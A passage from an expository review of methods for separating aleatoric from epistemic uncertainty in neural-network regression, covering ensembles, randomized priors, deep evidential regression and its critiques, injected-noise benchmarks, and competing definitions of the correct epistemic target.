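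Suppose a linear model has two weights and is trained on a single input, (1, 0). Training fits the first weight to the label and leaves the second at its random initial value, which has variance α² across the ensemble. At the new input (0.6, 0.8), the networks' predictions differ only because of the second weight, so their variance is 0.8²α² = 0.64α². This is 0.64 if α = 1 and 0.0064 if α = 0.1. In general, the variance is α² times the squared length of the part of the new input that is perpendicular to all the training inputs.

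If the true weights come from a prior with standard deviation τ, the correct epistemic variance is τ² times the same squared length. The ensemble's estimate is therefore off by a factor of (α/τ)², and is correct only if α equals τ. People usually choose the starting scale to make training stable, not to match a prior. Young checked the formula with 60 weights, 20 examples and ensembles of 256 models. The measured variance matched it with a median error of 1.9% over starting scales that differed by a factor of about 300.

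Practical ensembles use nonlinear networks, tuned initialization scales and early stopping. Young's interpretation places them somewhere between the cases covered by the two theorems, but the proofs do not establish where a given ensemble falls.

Networks that fit the same labels exactly also fit the same noise. In the two-weight example, if the one label contains noise of variance 0.01, all the networks make the same prediction at the training input (1, 0), and the error of that prediction has variance 0.01. A larger α would not make them disagree there, because training erases the first weight's starting value.

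### Refitting to labels with fresh noise

An experimenter who knows σ² can supply the missing variation. Osband and colleagues consider a linear model with normal noise of known variance σ² and an independent normal prior of variance τ² on each weight. Their recipe has three steps:

1. Add a fresh random error of variance σ² to every training label.
2. Draw a set of weights at random from the prior.
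3. Find the weights that minimise the squared error on the perturbed labels plus σ²/τ² times the squared distance from the weights drawn in step 2.

They proved that the result is an exact sample from the posterior. Repeating the procedure gives an ensemble whose disagreement equals the correct epistemic variance, apart from sampling error due to the finite number of members.

The simplest case has one unknown value, a prior with mean zero, and n labels yᵢ. Write r = σ²/τ². If ỹᵢ are the perturbed labels and θ̃ is the draw from the prior, the recipe returns

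(Σỹᵢ + rθ̃)/(n + r).

Its average is Σyᵢ/(n + r), the posterior mean. The fresh label errors contribute nσ² to the variance of the numerator, and the prior draw contributes r²τ² = rσ². Together these give (n + r)σ², and dividing by (n + r)² leaves σ²/(n + r), which is the posterior variance. Each source of randomness therefore supplies its own share of the spread, n/(n + r) from the labels and r/(n + r) from the prior draw. With σ² = 0.01 and τ² = 1:

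| Labels at the input | Correct epistemic variance | Perturbed labels only | Prior draw only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.000001 |

Without the perturbation, the spread is right where there are no labels, but with ten labels it is a thousand times too small. Leaving out the prior draw makes almost no difference where there are labels, but the ensemble then has zero spread where there are none. For a model with many weights, leaving out the perturbation replaces the posterior covariance by its square divided by τ². If the data have reduced the variance in some direction to 1% of the prior variance, the ensemble's variance in that direction is only 0.01% of the prior variance. As the prior becomes flat, the ensemble's variance goes to zero, which is why the members of an unperturbed ensemble of least-squares lines are all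 identical.

A prior on the weights is awkward for a neural network, because the starting weights already affect how it trains. Osband and colleagues instead give each member a second network with fixed random weights, called the prior function, and train the first network so that the sum of the two fits the perturbed labels. Near the training data, the trained network can cancel out the random one. Far from the data, the random networks still affect the predictions, so the members disagree. In the linear case, this is equivalent to the recipe above.

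The proof does not apply to nonlinear networks. Osband and colleagues tested the method on reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, and found that agents with prior functions performed much better than ensembles without them. How well an agent explores is indirect evidence about whether its epistemic variance has the right size. These experiments also used bootstrap resampling instead of normal noise, so that the perturbation could vary between states. If σ²(x) is known, an experimenter could instead add normal noise with that variance to each label.

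### One network with four outputs

Ensembles and posterior samples cost several passes per prediction. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, proposed a method that needs one pass through one network. The network treats the mean μ and the noise variance σ² at each input as unknown and outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, that describe a distribution over both:

- The noise variance follows an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β, which has mean β/(α − 1).
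- Given σ², the mean μ follows a normal distribution centred on γ with variance σ²/ν.

The prediction is γ, the aleatoric variance is the average of σ², and the epistemic variance is the variance of μ:

aleatoric = β/(α − 1)

epistemic = β/(ν(α − 1)).

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, just as it was σ²/n for n measurements at one input. So Amini and colleagues interpret ν as a count of "virtual observations" that support the predicted mean. The word "evidential" refers to this count, which is supposed to be high where the training data support the prediction.

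To train the network, they average over all the values of μ and σ² that the four outputs allow. A label then follows a Student-t distribution, which looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails. It has centre γ, 2α degrees of freedom and squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να). The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the label under this distribution, plus a penalty

λ|y − γ|(2ν + α),

which discourages the network from claiming much evidence where its prediction is wrong. The user sets λ.

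On nine public datasets, the evidential network matched or beat dropout and ensembles on the likelihood of the test labels. On the Boston housing data, it took 0.85 milliseconds per prediction, against 3.35 for an ensemble of five. But the test likelihood depends only on the predicted Student-t distribution, so it does not show whether the network's aleatoric and epistemic variances are correct.

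### Why the likelihood leaves the split open

The Student-t distribution has three parameters, and the network has four outputs. Since (1 + ν)/ν = 1 + 1/ν, β and ν affect the distribution only through the product β(1 + 1/ν). Any pair with the same product gives exactly the same prediction. With α = 2 and a product of 2:

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
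| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.98 |

All four rows assign the same probability to every possible label, so the likelihood cannot favour one of them.

More data do not help the evidential loss separate epistemic from aleatoric variance, even if the data are repeated labels at the same input. In an ordinary Bayesian model, all the labels at one input share one unknown mean, so their average converges to it. The evidential loss averages over μ separately for each label, as if every label had its own mean. With unlimited labels at an input where σ² = 0.01, the best-fitting distribution has a total variance of 0.01, all of which is noise. The likelihood would be equally high if the network assigned half of that variance to epistemic uncertainty.

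The penalty is lower for some rows than for others, but for reasons unrelated to the noise. It contains ν and not β, so the loss always falls if ν decreases while β changes to keep the product constant. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, conclude that the loss has its minimum at ν = 0 for any data. At that limit, the aleatoric variance is zero and all the uncertainty counts as epistemic.

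### What the epistemic output follows in practice

Evidential networks nevertheless give sensible-looking epistemic estimates, which rise where training data are scarce. To explain why, Meinert and colleagues repeated one of Amini and colleagues' experiments 50 times, with inputs between −4 and 4 and 1,000 labels from y = x³ plus noise of standard deviation 3.

During training, the penalty lowers ν in proportion to the prediction error. Where the network is slow to fit the function, the errors stay large for longer and ν falls further. Meinert and colleagues found that how small ν becomes depends mostly on the errors in the first passes through the data. The epistemic output therefore reflects how quickly the network learned each region. They conclude that comparing this output between inputs can be meaningful, but that its numerical values are not.

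The noise estimate was worse. Amini and colleagues had reported that their method captured the noise accurately on this problem, but Meinert and colleagues found that the estimated standard deviation peaked at about 0.7, while the true value was 3 everywhere (a variance of about 0.5 instead of 9). The width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3, so the network had learned the total spread but split it wrongly between noise and epistemic uncertainty.

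Deep evidential regression works as well as it does partly because its four interacting outputs slow the optimiser down. When Meinert and colleagues added a single evidence output to an ordinary loss with the same kind of penalty, training quickly drove that output to zero, and the epistemic estimate became useless.

They redefine the noise standard deviation as the width of the Student-t distribution, √(β(1 + ν)/(αν)), and the epistemic measure as 1/√ν. The width is 1 in every row of the table above, so the likelihood determines the new noise estimate. The new epistemic measure ranges from 0.1 to 10 over the same rows, so the likelihood still does not determine it. This measure is also the ratio of the old epistemic standard deviation to the old aleatoric one, so it no longer measures how far off the prediction may be in the units of the label.

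Meinert and colleagues also changed the penalty to divide each error by the width, so that noisy labels alone would not lower ν. They tested this on a narrow pulse with a noise variance of 0.0001 on its left and 0.01 on its right. The original loss gave a lopsided epistemic estimate because the estimate included some of the noise. A version of the new loss that used a normal distribution in place of the Student-t gave a symmetric estimate, but it varied more between training runs.

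On the real task of estimating depth from indoor photographs, the original epistemic output was nearly the same as the width of the Student-t distribution, which is closer to a noise estimate. Their own epistemic measure was less helpful there. They then trained an ordinary noise head and found that with longer training its standard deviation became better at distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar images, while its calibration got worse. So a method can distinguish these images well without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. They say they cannot fix the underlying problem.

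### Later critiques and the replies

Jürgens and colleagues compared a wide class of evidential methods, for regression, classification and counts, with the distribution of estimates that would result from training on many redrawn datasets. They found that the methods do not reproduce this distribution and that their epistemic values are relative. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, studied mainly classification. They proved that many of the losses train the network towards a fixed target that does not depend on the number of examples, so the epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with infinite data. They suggest training several models on resampled data and then training one evidential network to reproduce their spread, which takes more computation and loses part of the method's main advantage.

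The comparison by Jiménez and colleagues includes a test where the data-generating process is known. As the number of examples grew from 100 to 500, evidential regression's epistemic variance rose from 0.003 to 0.013, while the reference value fell from 0.041 to 0.013. The agreement at 500 examples looks like a coincidence, since the two values were moving in opposite directions.

*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) shows a different fault, in which the gradient shrinks to zero on examples with very high predicted uncertainty, so the network stops learning from them. Adding a term to the loss restores the gradient.

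Defenders of the method mostly appeal to its usefulness. Gao and colleagues stress how little compute a single pass takes. *ELECTRIC* (2026), a paper on CT reconstruction, concedes that the four outputs need not be an exact posterior and judges them instead by their calibration, their correlation with actual errors and the quality of the final images. Meinert and colleagues accept a version of this defence. If a high value only causes a system to hand the case to a person, its exact size matters little. The defence does not extend to uses that depend on the size, such as adding the epistemic variance to a known σ² to get a prediction interval.

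### Supplying the missing number from outside

A regulariser or a prior can pick one row of the table, but it adds no observation that bears on the choice. Wang (2026), in *PEEL*, makes this argument and proposes to measure the noise variance separately. Write V for the total variance that the likelihood determines, and u for the measured noise variance. If u lies between zero and V, the other two outputs follow:

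β = (α − 1)u

ν = u/(V − u).

In the table, V = 2 and α = 2. A measured noise variance of 0.4 gives β = 0.4 and ν = 0.4/1.6 = 0.25, which is the third row. The epistemic variance is then V − u, again the total minus the known noise.

Wang tested the idea on simulated CT scans, where the measurement noise is known from physics. A network learned to reconstruct clean images of 32 by 32 pixels from noisy scans, using only the Student-t likelihood. Wang then froze the network, passed 32 noisy versions of each scan through it, and trained an extra output to predict the variance of the reconstructions. On 30 new objects at five radiation levels, this output's ranking of pixels by noise had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.95 with the ranking from 400 fresh repeats. The predicted variances were less accurate in size, typically off by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.6. The measured noise was below the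 total for about 99% of pixels, as the formulas require.

Wang measures the variance of the network's output when the scan is repeated. This variance depends on the network as well as on the physics. A network that nearly ignored its input would give almost the same image every time, so its noise variance would be close to zero and the formulas would classify nearly all its error as epistemic. The variance Wang measures differs from the spread that would remain in the true pixel value given one noisy scan. Wang's experiment has no true value for the epistemic part, so it cannot be used to check whether the subtraction gives the right answer.

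## How close do estimates come to noise that was injected?

An experimenter who injects the noise knows the correct aleatoric estimate in advance, and several studies have used it to score the methods described so far. The most systematic is DeepUQ, in which Nevin and colleagues tested two methods on four kinds of data at three noise levels.

The data were points on a straight line or simulated galaxy images, with noise in either the labels or the inputs. The true outputs ranged evenly from 0 to 2, and the noise in the output had a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. The training set had 90,000 examples for the line and 4,500 for the images. One method was an ensemble of ten networks with noise heads, trained with the β-NLL loss at β = 0.5. Its noise estimate was the square root of the networks' average predicted variance. The other was evidential regression in the form that Meinert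 and colleagues recommend, where the noise estimate is the width of the predicted Student-t distribution.

Estimates from both methods rose with the injected noise on all four kinds of data. Nevin and colleagues called a run well calibrated if the true noise level lay within one standard deviation of the mean estimate, with both statistics computed over the test examples. Seven of the 12 ensemble runs and two of the 12 evidential runs met this condition.

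On the line data, the ensemble's estimates were slightly too high at a noise level of 0.01 but close enough to the injected noise to pass at 0.05 and 0.1. Most evidential estimates were too high at 0.01 and too low at the other two levels. Both methods did worst on images with noisy inputs, especially at 0.1.

### What the counts measure

The criterion favours methods whose estimates scatter. The injected noise has the same size everywhere, so a perfect method would return 0.1 for every test example. A method whose estimates average 0.099 with a standard deviation of 0.0005 would fail, although its average is only 1% off, while one whose estimates average 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.04 would pass, although its average is 30% off. The counts of seven and two therefore do not show how large the errors were, or even that the ensemble's errors were smaller.

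As the previous section explained, the likelihood doesn't determine how to divide uncertainty into noise and epistemic uncertainty, but it does determine the width of the Student-t distribution. The undetermined division therefore cannot explain why evidential regression got the width wrong. One possible cause is that a Student-t distribution has heavier tails than the injected noise. Its standard deviation is √(α/(α − 1)) times its width, or 1.22 times if α = 3, so a width fitted to normally distributed errors comes out below σ. The penalty in the loss grows with α, which tends to keep α small and the tails heavy. This would produce underestimates like those at 0.05 and 0.1, but nobody has checked whether it did.

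Nevin and colleagues also list the squared error on validation data at the end of training, for the lowest and highest noise levels:

| Data | Noise in | Ensemble, σ² = 0.0001 | Evidential, σ² = 0.0001 | Ensemble, σ² = 0.01 | Evidential, σ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | labels | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0.0097 |
| Line | inputs | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0091 | 0.0092 |
| Images | labels | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.0099 | 0.0086 |
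| Images | inputs | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0047 | 0.0042 |

The excess risk is the error minus the noise variance σ². For the ensemble on images with label noise of variance 0.0001, the excess risk was 0.0005, five times the noise variance. A noise head that learned from residuals of this size would return a standard deviation of about 0.024 instead of the true 0.01. At a noise variance of 0.01, the same misfit would raise the estimated standard deviation by only 2 or 3%. Low noise is therefore harder for a noise head to estimate, even though it makes the function easier to learn.

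The study did not score epistemic estimates. This would have been hard on the line, because the correct epistemic variance is close to zero with 90,000 training pairs.

### Noise in the inputs

In the last row of the table, the error at the higher noise level is less than half of σ². A prediction's expected squared error cannot be lower than the irreducible variance, so the irreducible variance for these images cannot be 0.01.

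The value of 0.01 comes from the conversion of input noise into output noise described at the start, a standard rule called propagation of error. A small error in an input changes f(x) by about the slope of f times that error, so

σ_y = |slope| × σ_x.

If several inputs have independent errors, their contributions add as variances. For the straight line and the pixel sum, the rule is exact.

Propagation gives the scatter in the computed output when someone measures the same object repeatedly, so the true output is fixed and the reading varies. Aleatoric uncertainty, as defined at the start, is the spread of the outcome at a given input. Because the network's input is the noisy reading, this is the spread of true outputs for a fixed reading. The two spreads differ whenever the learner has information about which true values are likely.

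For a normally distributed input the difference has a simple formula. Suppose that the true x has variance t² across the dataset, the reading adds an independent normal error of variance σ_x², and y = mx. Before the reading, the uncertainty about x is t². The reading contributes information with variance σ_x², and for normal distributions the reciprocals of the variances add:

1/(variance of x given the reading) = 1/t² + 1/σ_x².

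Multiplying the resulting variance by m² gives

variance of y given the reading = m²t²σ_x²/(t² + σ_x²).

For a linear function with slope m and normally distributed inputs with standard deviation t, input noise with standard deviation σ_x leaves a variance of m²σ_x²t²/(t² + σ_x²) in the output once the noisy reading is known. This is always below the propagated value m²σ_x². With m = 0.2 and σ_x = 0.5, propagation gives 0.01, while the formula gives 0.0097 for t = 3, 0.008 for t = 1, and only 0.005 for t = 0.5, where noise makes up half of the variance in the readings. If the inputs average zero, the best prediction from the noisy readings has slope mt²/(t² + σ_x²) instead of m, so a network that learned the true slope would predict less accurately.

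The outputs in DeepUQ were uniform, not normal, so the formula does not apply directly, but the same reasoning does. A noisy reading that implies an output of −0.05 must come from a true output of at least 0, the bottom of the range. Knowing the range reduces the error only near its two ends. If the outputs were uniform from 0 to 2 at every slope, the lowest possible expected squared error would be 0.0091. The errors in the table for the line with noisy inputs are 0.0091 and 0.0092. With 10,000 validation examples, chance would move these figures by only about 0.00014, which is too little to explain the gap between them and 0.01.

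For the images, knowing the two ends of the range would again lower the variance only to 0.0091, so the rest of the reduction must come from what galaxies look like. Suppose a galaxy's light falls evenly on 256 of the 1,024 pixels, and the network has learned which ones. Adding up only those pixels gives a noise variance of 0.0025 instead of 0.01, because the other 768 pixels contribute noise and no light. Real galaxies fade towards the edge, so the exact figure depends on the shapes in the dataset. Nevin and colleagues varied only the radius, brightness and orientation of their galaxies, which left the networks plenty of regularity to learn.

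If the validation images contained the same noise as the training images, the irreducible variance was at most about 0.0042, which is a standard deviation of 0.065. A noise estimate of 0.065 would then have been about right but would have looked 35% too low against the reference of 0.1. This argument follows from the definitions, but nobody has tested whether it explains any of the mismatch in DeepUQ. It cannot explain the errors in the noise estimates on data with label noise, where σ is the spread of the labels by construction.

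### A pendulum with noisy timings

An earlier study, *Deeply Uncertain* (Caldeira and Nord, 2020), also used propagated error as the true value. It simulated a student's pendulum experiment. The network had to predict the gravitational acceleration, g = 4π²L/T², from the pendulum's mass, swing angle, length L and ten timings of its period T. The length always had 2% noise. The relative noise in the timings varied between examples, so the network had to infer it from the scatter in the ten timings.

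The comparison covered an ensemble of ten networks, a Bayesian neural network, and concrete dropout, a version of dropout that tunes its own rate during training. Each method was trained on 90,000 examples. The table gives the correlation between the estimated noise and the propagated noise, averaged over six runs.

| Noise in the timings | Ensemble | Concrete dropout | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
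| 1% to 5% | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.01 |
| 1% to 20% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

When the noise varied little, all three methods returned roughly the average noise for every example. Caldeira and Nord suggest that networks first learn to predict the average of the training set and may never learn more than that if the examples differ too little.

Error propagation shows that the differences were small. The relative error in g combines 2% from the length with 2ν/√10 from the timings, where ν is the relative noise in a single timing. As ν rises from 1% to 5%, the total rises only from 2.1% to 3.7%. At ν = 20%, it reaches 12.8%. A standard deviation estimated from ten timings is also uncertain by about a quarter, which makes noise levels within the narrowest range harder to distinguish.

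Even with wider ranges, the ensemble and concrete dropout overestimated low noise and underestimated high noise. Caldeira and Nord attributed this to an uneven mix of noise levels in the training set. Some of this pattern may be correct, because they computed the reference from the scatter of the same ten timings. An extreme reference value is therefore partly chance, and a good estimate should lie closer to the average. The argument about noisy inputs also applies, but only near the ends of the range. The training values of g never exceeded 15, so a network that has learned this limit should estimate less than the propagated 12.8% for readings that imply a g of about 14.

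Caldeira and Nord point out that a method that gives every example the average noise level can still do well on the usual calibration check, which counts how many outcomes fall inside the predicted intervals. Intervals that are too wide for half the examples and too narrow for the other half can contain the right number of outcomes overall. A researcher who didn't know the true noise level would not notice the problem. Caldeira and Nord recommend checking whether the noise estimates vary between examples and, if they don't, adding noisier examples to the training set.

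Because the formula for g is known exactly, the epistemic estimates could also be checked outside the training range. For true values above 15, none of the methods predicted more than about 15. Disagreement within the ensemble and within the Bayesian network rose slowly, far less than their errors. Concrete dropout had tuned its dropout rates to below 0.0001, so almost no units switched off and its epistemic estimate was nearly always zero.

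### Noise that grows with the input

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, used labels with two sources of noise:

y = x sin(x) + ε₁x + ε₂,

where ε₁ and ε₂ each have a standard deviation of 0.3. The noise variance is 0.09x² + 0.09, which rises from 0.09 at x = 0 to 9.09 at x = 10. They trained on 1,000 examples between 0 and 10 and looked at plots of the estimates up to x = 15.

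Beyond x = 10, the noise estimates from ensembles and from Flipout, a variational method, stayed constant while the true noise kept growing. A single network with a noise head continued the trend. Dropout gave too much epistemic uncertainty among the training data. In a separate test on photographs of faces, Flipout gave almost no epistemic uncertainty, which the two authors attribute to how it reduces variance during training. A simpler explanation may be that they had disabled its prior, since without a prior the loss has no term that favors spread in the weights.

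Changing the loss from the Gaussian negative log-likelihood to β-NLL altered both the epistemic and the noise estimates. A noise head learns from the residuals of the mean prediction, so anything that changes the mean also changes the noise estimate. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori nevertheless call this interaction unexpected, because they think noise should be unrelated to the model.

*Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* (Chen and Yu, 2026) compares a five-member ensemble with Bayes by Backprop, a variational method that learns a normal distribution for every weight, and DropConnect, which resembles dropout but switches off individual weights instead of whole units. The true noise variance averaged 3.09 over the test inputs. The table gives averages over five datasets, and its fourth column is the true noise variance plus the squared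 error of the mean prediction.

| Method | Training examples | Noise estimate | True noise plus squared error of the mean | Epistemic estimate | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | 100 | 11.10 | 11.98 | 0.44 | 8.88 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 1,000 | 3.27 | 3.19 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| DropConnect | 100 | 3.50 | 3.38 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| DropConnect | 1,000 | 3.62 | 3.21 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
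| Ensemble | 100 | 3.33 | 3.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Ensemble | 1,000 | 3.19 | 3.23 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The noise estimates are within 13% of the sum of true noise and squared error, as the theory of the noise head predicts. With 100 examples, Bayes by Backprop missed the last peak of the curve and counted the resulting error as noise. Its sampled networks predicted similar wrong curves, so the squared error was about 20 times the epistemic estimate.

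With 100 examples, the ensemble's average noise estimate was within 8% of the truth, but its typical error at a single input was 1.08, about a third of the average noise. With 1,000 examples, this error fell to 0.39.

The loss also affected the noise estimate. With 500 examples, the ensemble's average estimate was 5.44 using the ordinary Gaussian loss and 3.32 using β = 0.5. The squared error of the mean also fell, from 1.59 to 0.11, so most of the improvement came from a better fit. This agrees with Yi and Bessa, whose best noise estimates also came with the most accurate means.

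Chen and Yu then supplied ε₁ to the networks as a second input, which left only ε₂ as noise, with a variance of 0.09 everywhere. The ensemble's average estimate was 0.089, while Bayes by Backprop gave 0.239 and DropConnect 0.527, nearly six times the true value. All three had been within about 25% of the true value when the noise was larger, so a method that is accurate on noisy data may not be accurate on less noisy data.

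The score for the whole forecast, which compares the full predicted distribution with the outcome, did not reflect any of this. With 1,000 examples and only x as input, the three methods had nearly identical scores (0.903 to 0.911), although DropConnect's epistemic estimate was four times the ensemble's. Beyond x = 10, the 90% intervals from all three methods contained only 30% to 35% of the outcomes.

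With real data the true noise is unknown, but it should not depend on the number of training records, which allows a weaker check. Chen and Yu predicted the output of a wind turbine from recent power and wind speed. When the training set grew from 10% to 100% of the records, the ensemble's noise estimate more than doubled. With few records, further training roughly halved the error on the training data but left the error on unused records from the same period almost unchanged. The networks had memorised some of the scatter, and their noise heads learned from the scatter that remained. The ratio of total variance to actual squared error rose from 0.65 at 10% to 1.65 at 100%.

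*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) tests a newer method on a harder noise pattern. It trains on y = x³ for inputs between −4 and 4 and adds noise only between −2 and 2, with a standard deviation that rises from 0 to 20. Judging by the published curve, the estimate follows this standard deviation closely. But the method returns one number for both kinds of uncertainty, and that number also rises outside the training range, so someone who did not already know where the noise was could not tell from the estimate alone which kind was responsible.

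### Should an epistemic estimate react to noise?

Researchers often test a method by adding noise and checking that only the aleatoric estimate goes up. Chen and Yu explain why it should. If every network's predicted distribution gains independent noise of variance τ², the average noise variance rises by τ² and the variance of the predicted means does not change.

This holds if the networks stay the same. But noise in the training labels also changes what the networks learn, and for the least-squares line, the correct epistemic variance rises with σ² as a result.

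Epistemic uncertainty rises noticeably with label noise when the dataset is small. For a curve with ten parameters fitted to 50 labels, the average leverage is 10/50 = 0.2, so raising the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 should raise the typical epistemic standard deviation from about 0.022 to 0.089. With DeepUQ's 90,000 pairs, the rise would be too small to notice. A flat epistemic estimate is therefore wrong only when the dataset is small.

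In *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Ramirez, Alcibar and colleagues (2026) tested a Bayesian network that predicts the oil temperature inside an electrical transformer. Training penalises predictions that violate the equation for heat flow. They added noise to the temperature and load measurements, with a standard deviation of 2%, 4% or 6% of the signal's maximum. The noise estimates rose with each increase in added noise, while the epistemic estimates stayed comparatively stable. Ramirez, Alcibar and colleagues conclude that this indicates proper calibration.

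A rising estimate shows that the method responds to noise, but an estimate of half the true size would also rise. Ramirez and colleagues chose the noise, so they could have run a stronger test. By the propagation rule, the added variance at 4% noise should be four times that at 2%, and at 6% it should be nine times. The stable epistemic estimate is also hard to interpret. The heat equation restricts the candidate functions along with the data, so the correct rise in epistemic uncertainty might be small, but they have no correct value to compare the estimate with.

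Tan, Wang and McBeth (2024), in *Deep Evidential Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Prediction*, trained an evidential network to predict the radiation dose in each small volume of a patient's body from a CT scan. They added noise only after training, with a standard deviation of 0.5, to CT values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They then divided each method's uncertainties by their maximum and compared the resulting distribution with a uniform one. By this measure, the evidential network's noise estimate shifted about ten times as much as its epistemic estimate, which they read as support for the usual interpretation of the two.

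That reading has several problems. The network was trained on ordinary scans, so scans this noisy were unlike anything in its training set, and a good epistemic estimate should have risen. Because the measure divides by the maximum, it would also have shown no change if the noise had doubled the uncertainty everywhere. And the disagreement among five separately trained networks, which is the usual epistemic estimate, shifted as much as the evidential noise estimate did. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the aleatoric part of an ensemble's total variance, but they describe computing the variance of the networks' outputs, which is the epistemic part.

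A third experiment, in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025), trained models on 50 points with a gap in the middle, few enough for the correct rise in epistemic uncertainty to be visible. When the standard deviation of the label noise was raised from 0.05 to 0.2, the variance of a Gaussian process and of Monte Carlo dropout rose considerably near the data, while that of a sampled Bayesian network stayed about the same. The Bayesian network did best by the usual test, in which the epistemic estimate should not change with the noise, but according to the least-squares result its variance should have risen too.

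However, dropout's rise does not show that the method works. Its variance was nearly constant across the input range, even in the gap, where the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network both gave higher uncertainty. The Gaussian process's intervals may also include the label noise, which would widen them regardless of any change in epistemic uncertainty. These are visual comparisons of a few fits, so they are weak evidence about any single method, but they show that a method can do well on the usual test while behaving wrongly.

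The same issue affects benchmarks that compare epistemic estimates with the density of the training data. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes a test on a noisy sine curve. Some regions have many examples and a noise level of 0.05, others have half as many examples and a level of 0.25, and some have no data. The benchmark scores the noise estimate against the injected values. It treats epistemic uncertainty as having no explicit true value and shows that estimate next to the sparsity of the data.

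Epistemic variance depends on the noise level as well as the number of examples. If it behaves like σ²/n, as it does for n repeated measurements, halving the number of examples doubles it, and raising the noise level from 0.05 to 0.25 multiplies it by 25. The noisier regions, which have half as many examples, should therefore have about 50 times the epistemic variance of the dense ones, almost all of it due to the noise. A method that estimated only a doubling would account for the sparsity but underestimate the epistemic variance by a factor of 25. To catch this error, a benchmark also needs a reference value for the epistemic variance, such as the posterior that Wizgall and colleagues compute for functions drawn from a known prior.

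## What is the correct epistemic value to test against?

Experimenters who add the label noise themselves know the correct aleatoric variance at every input, but researchers disagree about the correct epistemic value. Three candidates are in use for squared error, and they can give very different values for the same prediction.

### Three candidate targets

Suppose an experimenter draws a function f at random from a known prior, adds noise of known variance to the labels, and calculates the posterior for f(x) at an input x. The posterior has mean 1.0 and variance 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2). A network trained on the same labels predicts 1.3. The true value, which only the experimenter knows, also happens to be 1.3.

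The posterior variance is 0.04, whatever the network predicts. The excess risk, the squared distance between the prediction and the true function, is zero. Wizgall and colleagues propose a third measure, posterior risk, which is the expected squared error of the network's prediction, averaged over all the functions that the posterior allows. Write F for a value of f(x) drawn from the posterior, m and v for the posterior mean and variance, and a for the prediction. Then

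(F − a)² = (F − m)² + 2(F − m)(m − a) + (m − a)².

Over the posterior, the first term averages v. The middle term averages zero because F − m does. So

epistemic part of the posterior risk = v + (m − a)²,

which is 0.04 + 0.3² = 0.13 in the example. Adding σ² gives the full posterior risk, the expected squared error against a new label.

| Candidate | Formula | Network predicts 1.3 | Network predicts 1.0 |
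|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior variance | v | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Excess risk | (a − f)² | 0 | 0.09 |
| Posterior risk without σ² | v + (m − a)² | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Posterior variance depends only on the prior, the noise and the data, so it is the same for every network. It measures how much uncertainty remains after seeing the training data, which matters to someone deciding whether to collect more. But it would still be 0.04 if the network predicted 5, and a user who relied on that prediction would be badly misled.

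Excess risk includes this kind of error and needs no prior. It measures how much a perfect model would improve on this one, so it suits an experimenter who wants to know how good a finished model is. As a measure of uncertainty, though, it can be zero when a prediction is right only by luck. Here the network's prediction of 1.3 matched f(x), so its excess risk was zero. But if the posterior is normal, 0.8 is a more probable value of f(x) than 1.3, and at 0.8 the squared error would have been 0.25, so the network had no grounds for reporting zero uncertainty.

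Posterior risk is the expected loss of a particular prediction, given the data and the prior. It rises when the data are scarce and also when the network has fitted them badly. Its weakness is that it depends on the prior. Suppose a second analyst allows f to change more quickly between inputs and gets the same posterior mean but a variance of 0.25. For that analyst the epistemic part is 0.34 instead of 0.13, and neither analyst has made a mistake. One of them could be called correct only if f had really been drawn from one of the two priors, and real functions, such as the one behind house prices, are not drawn from a prior. Labels reduce the disagreement. With ten labels at the input and σ² = 0.01, the two posterior variances would differ by about 2%. The choice of prior therefore matters most where data are scarce, which is also where epistemic uncertainty is largest.

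The three candidates are closely related. By the derivation above, the epistemic part of posterior risk is the posterior average of excess risk. If the network predicts the posterior mean, this average also equals the posterior variance. For the least-squares line with a flat prior, both equal σ²h(x).

Jürgens et al. and Jiménez et al. used a different reference, which averages over the training sets the experimenter might have drawn. Wizgall et al. object that this does not describe the training set the learner actually has. If datasets of a given size usually have ten examples in some region but this one has none, the average will understate the epistemic uncertainty there.

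### A benchmark with a known posterior

To score methods against all three candidates, Wizgall and colleagues had to choose the priors themselves. For each task, they drew a function from a prior, evaluated it at the inputs of a real dataset and added noise. They then conditioned the same prior on the noisy labels, treating the noise variances as known. The true function is therefore one draw from the posterior. As a check, they found that its value fell inside the posterior's central 90% interval 90% of the time.

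The tasks combined the inputs of 13 datasets with the following settings:

- Three families of prior: Gaussian processes, sums of 200 decision trees (which give functions with steps), and small neural networks with random weights.
- Four noise patterns: constant noise, noise that rises smoothly in one direction, noise with two separate peaks, and noise that jumps at a boundary.
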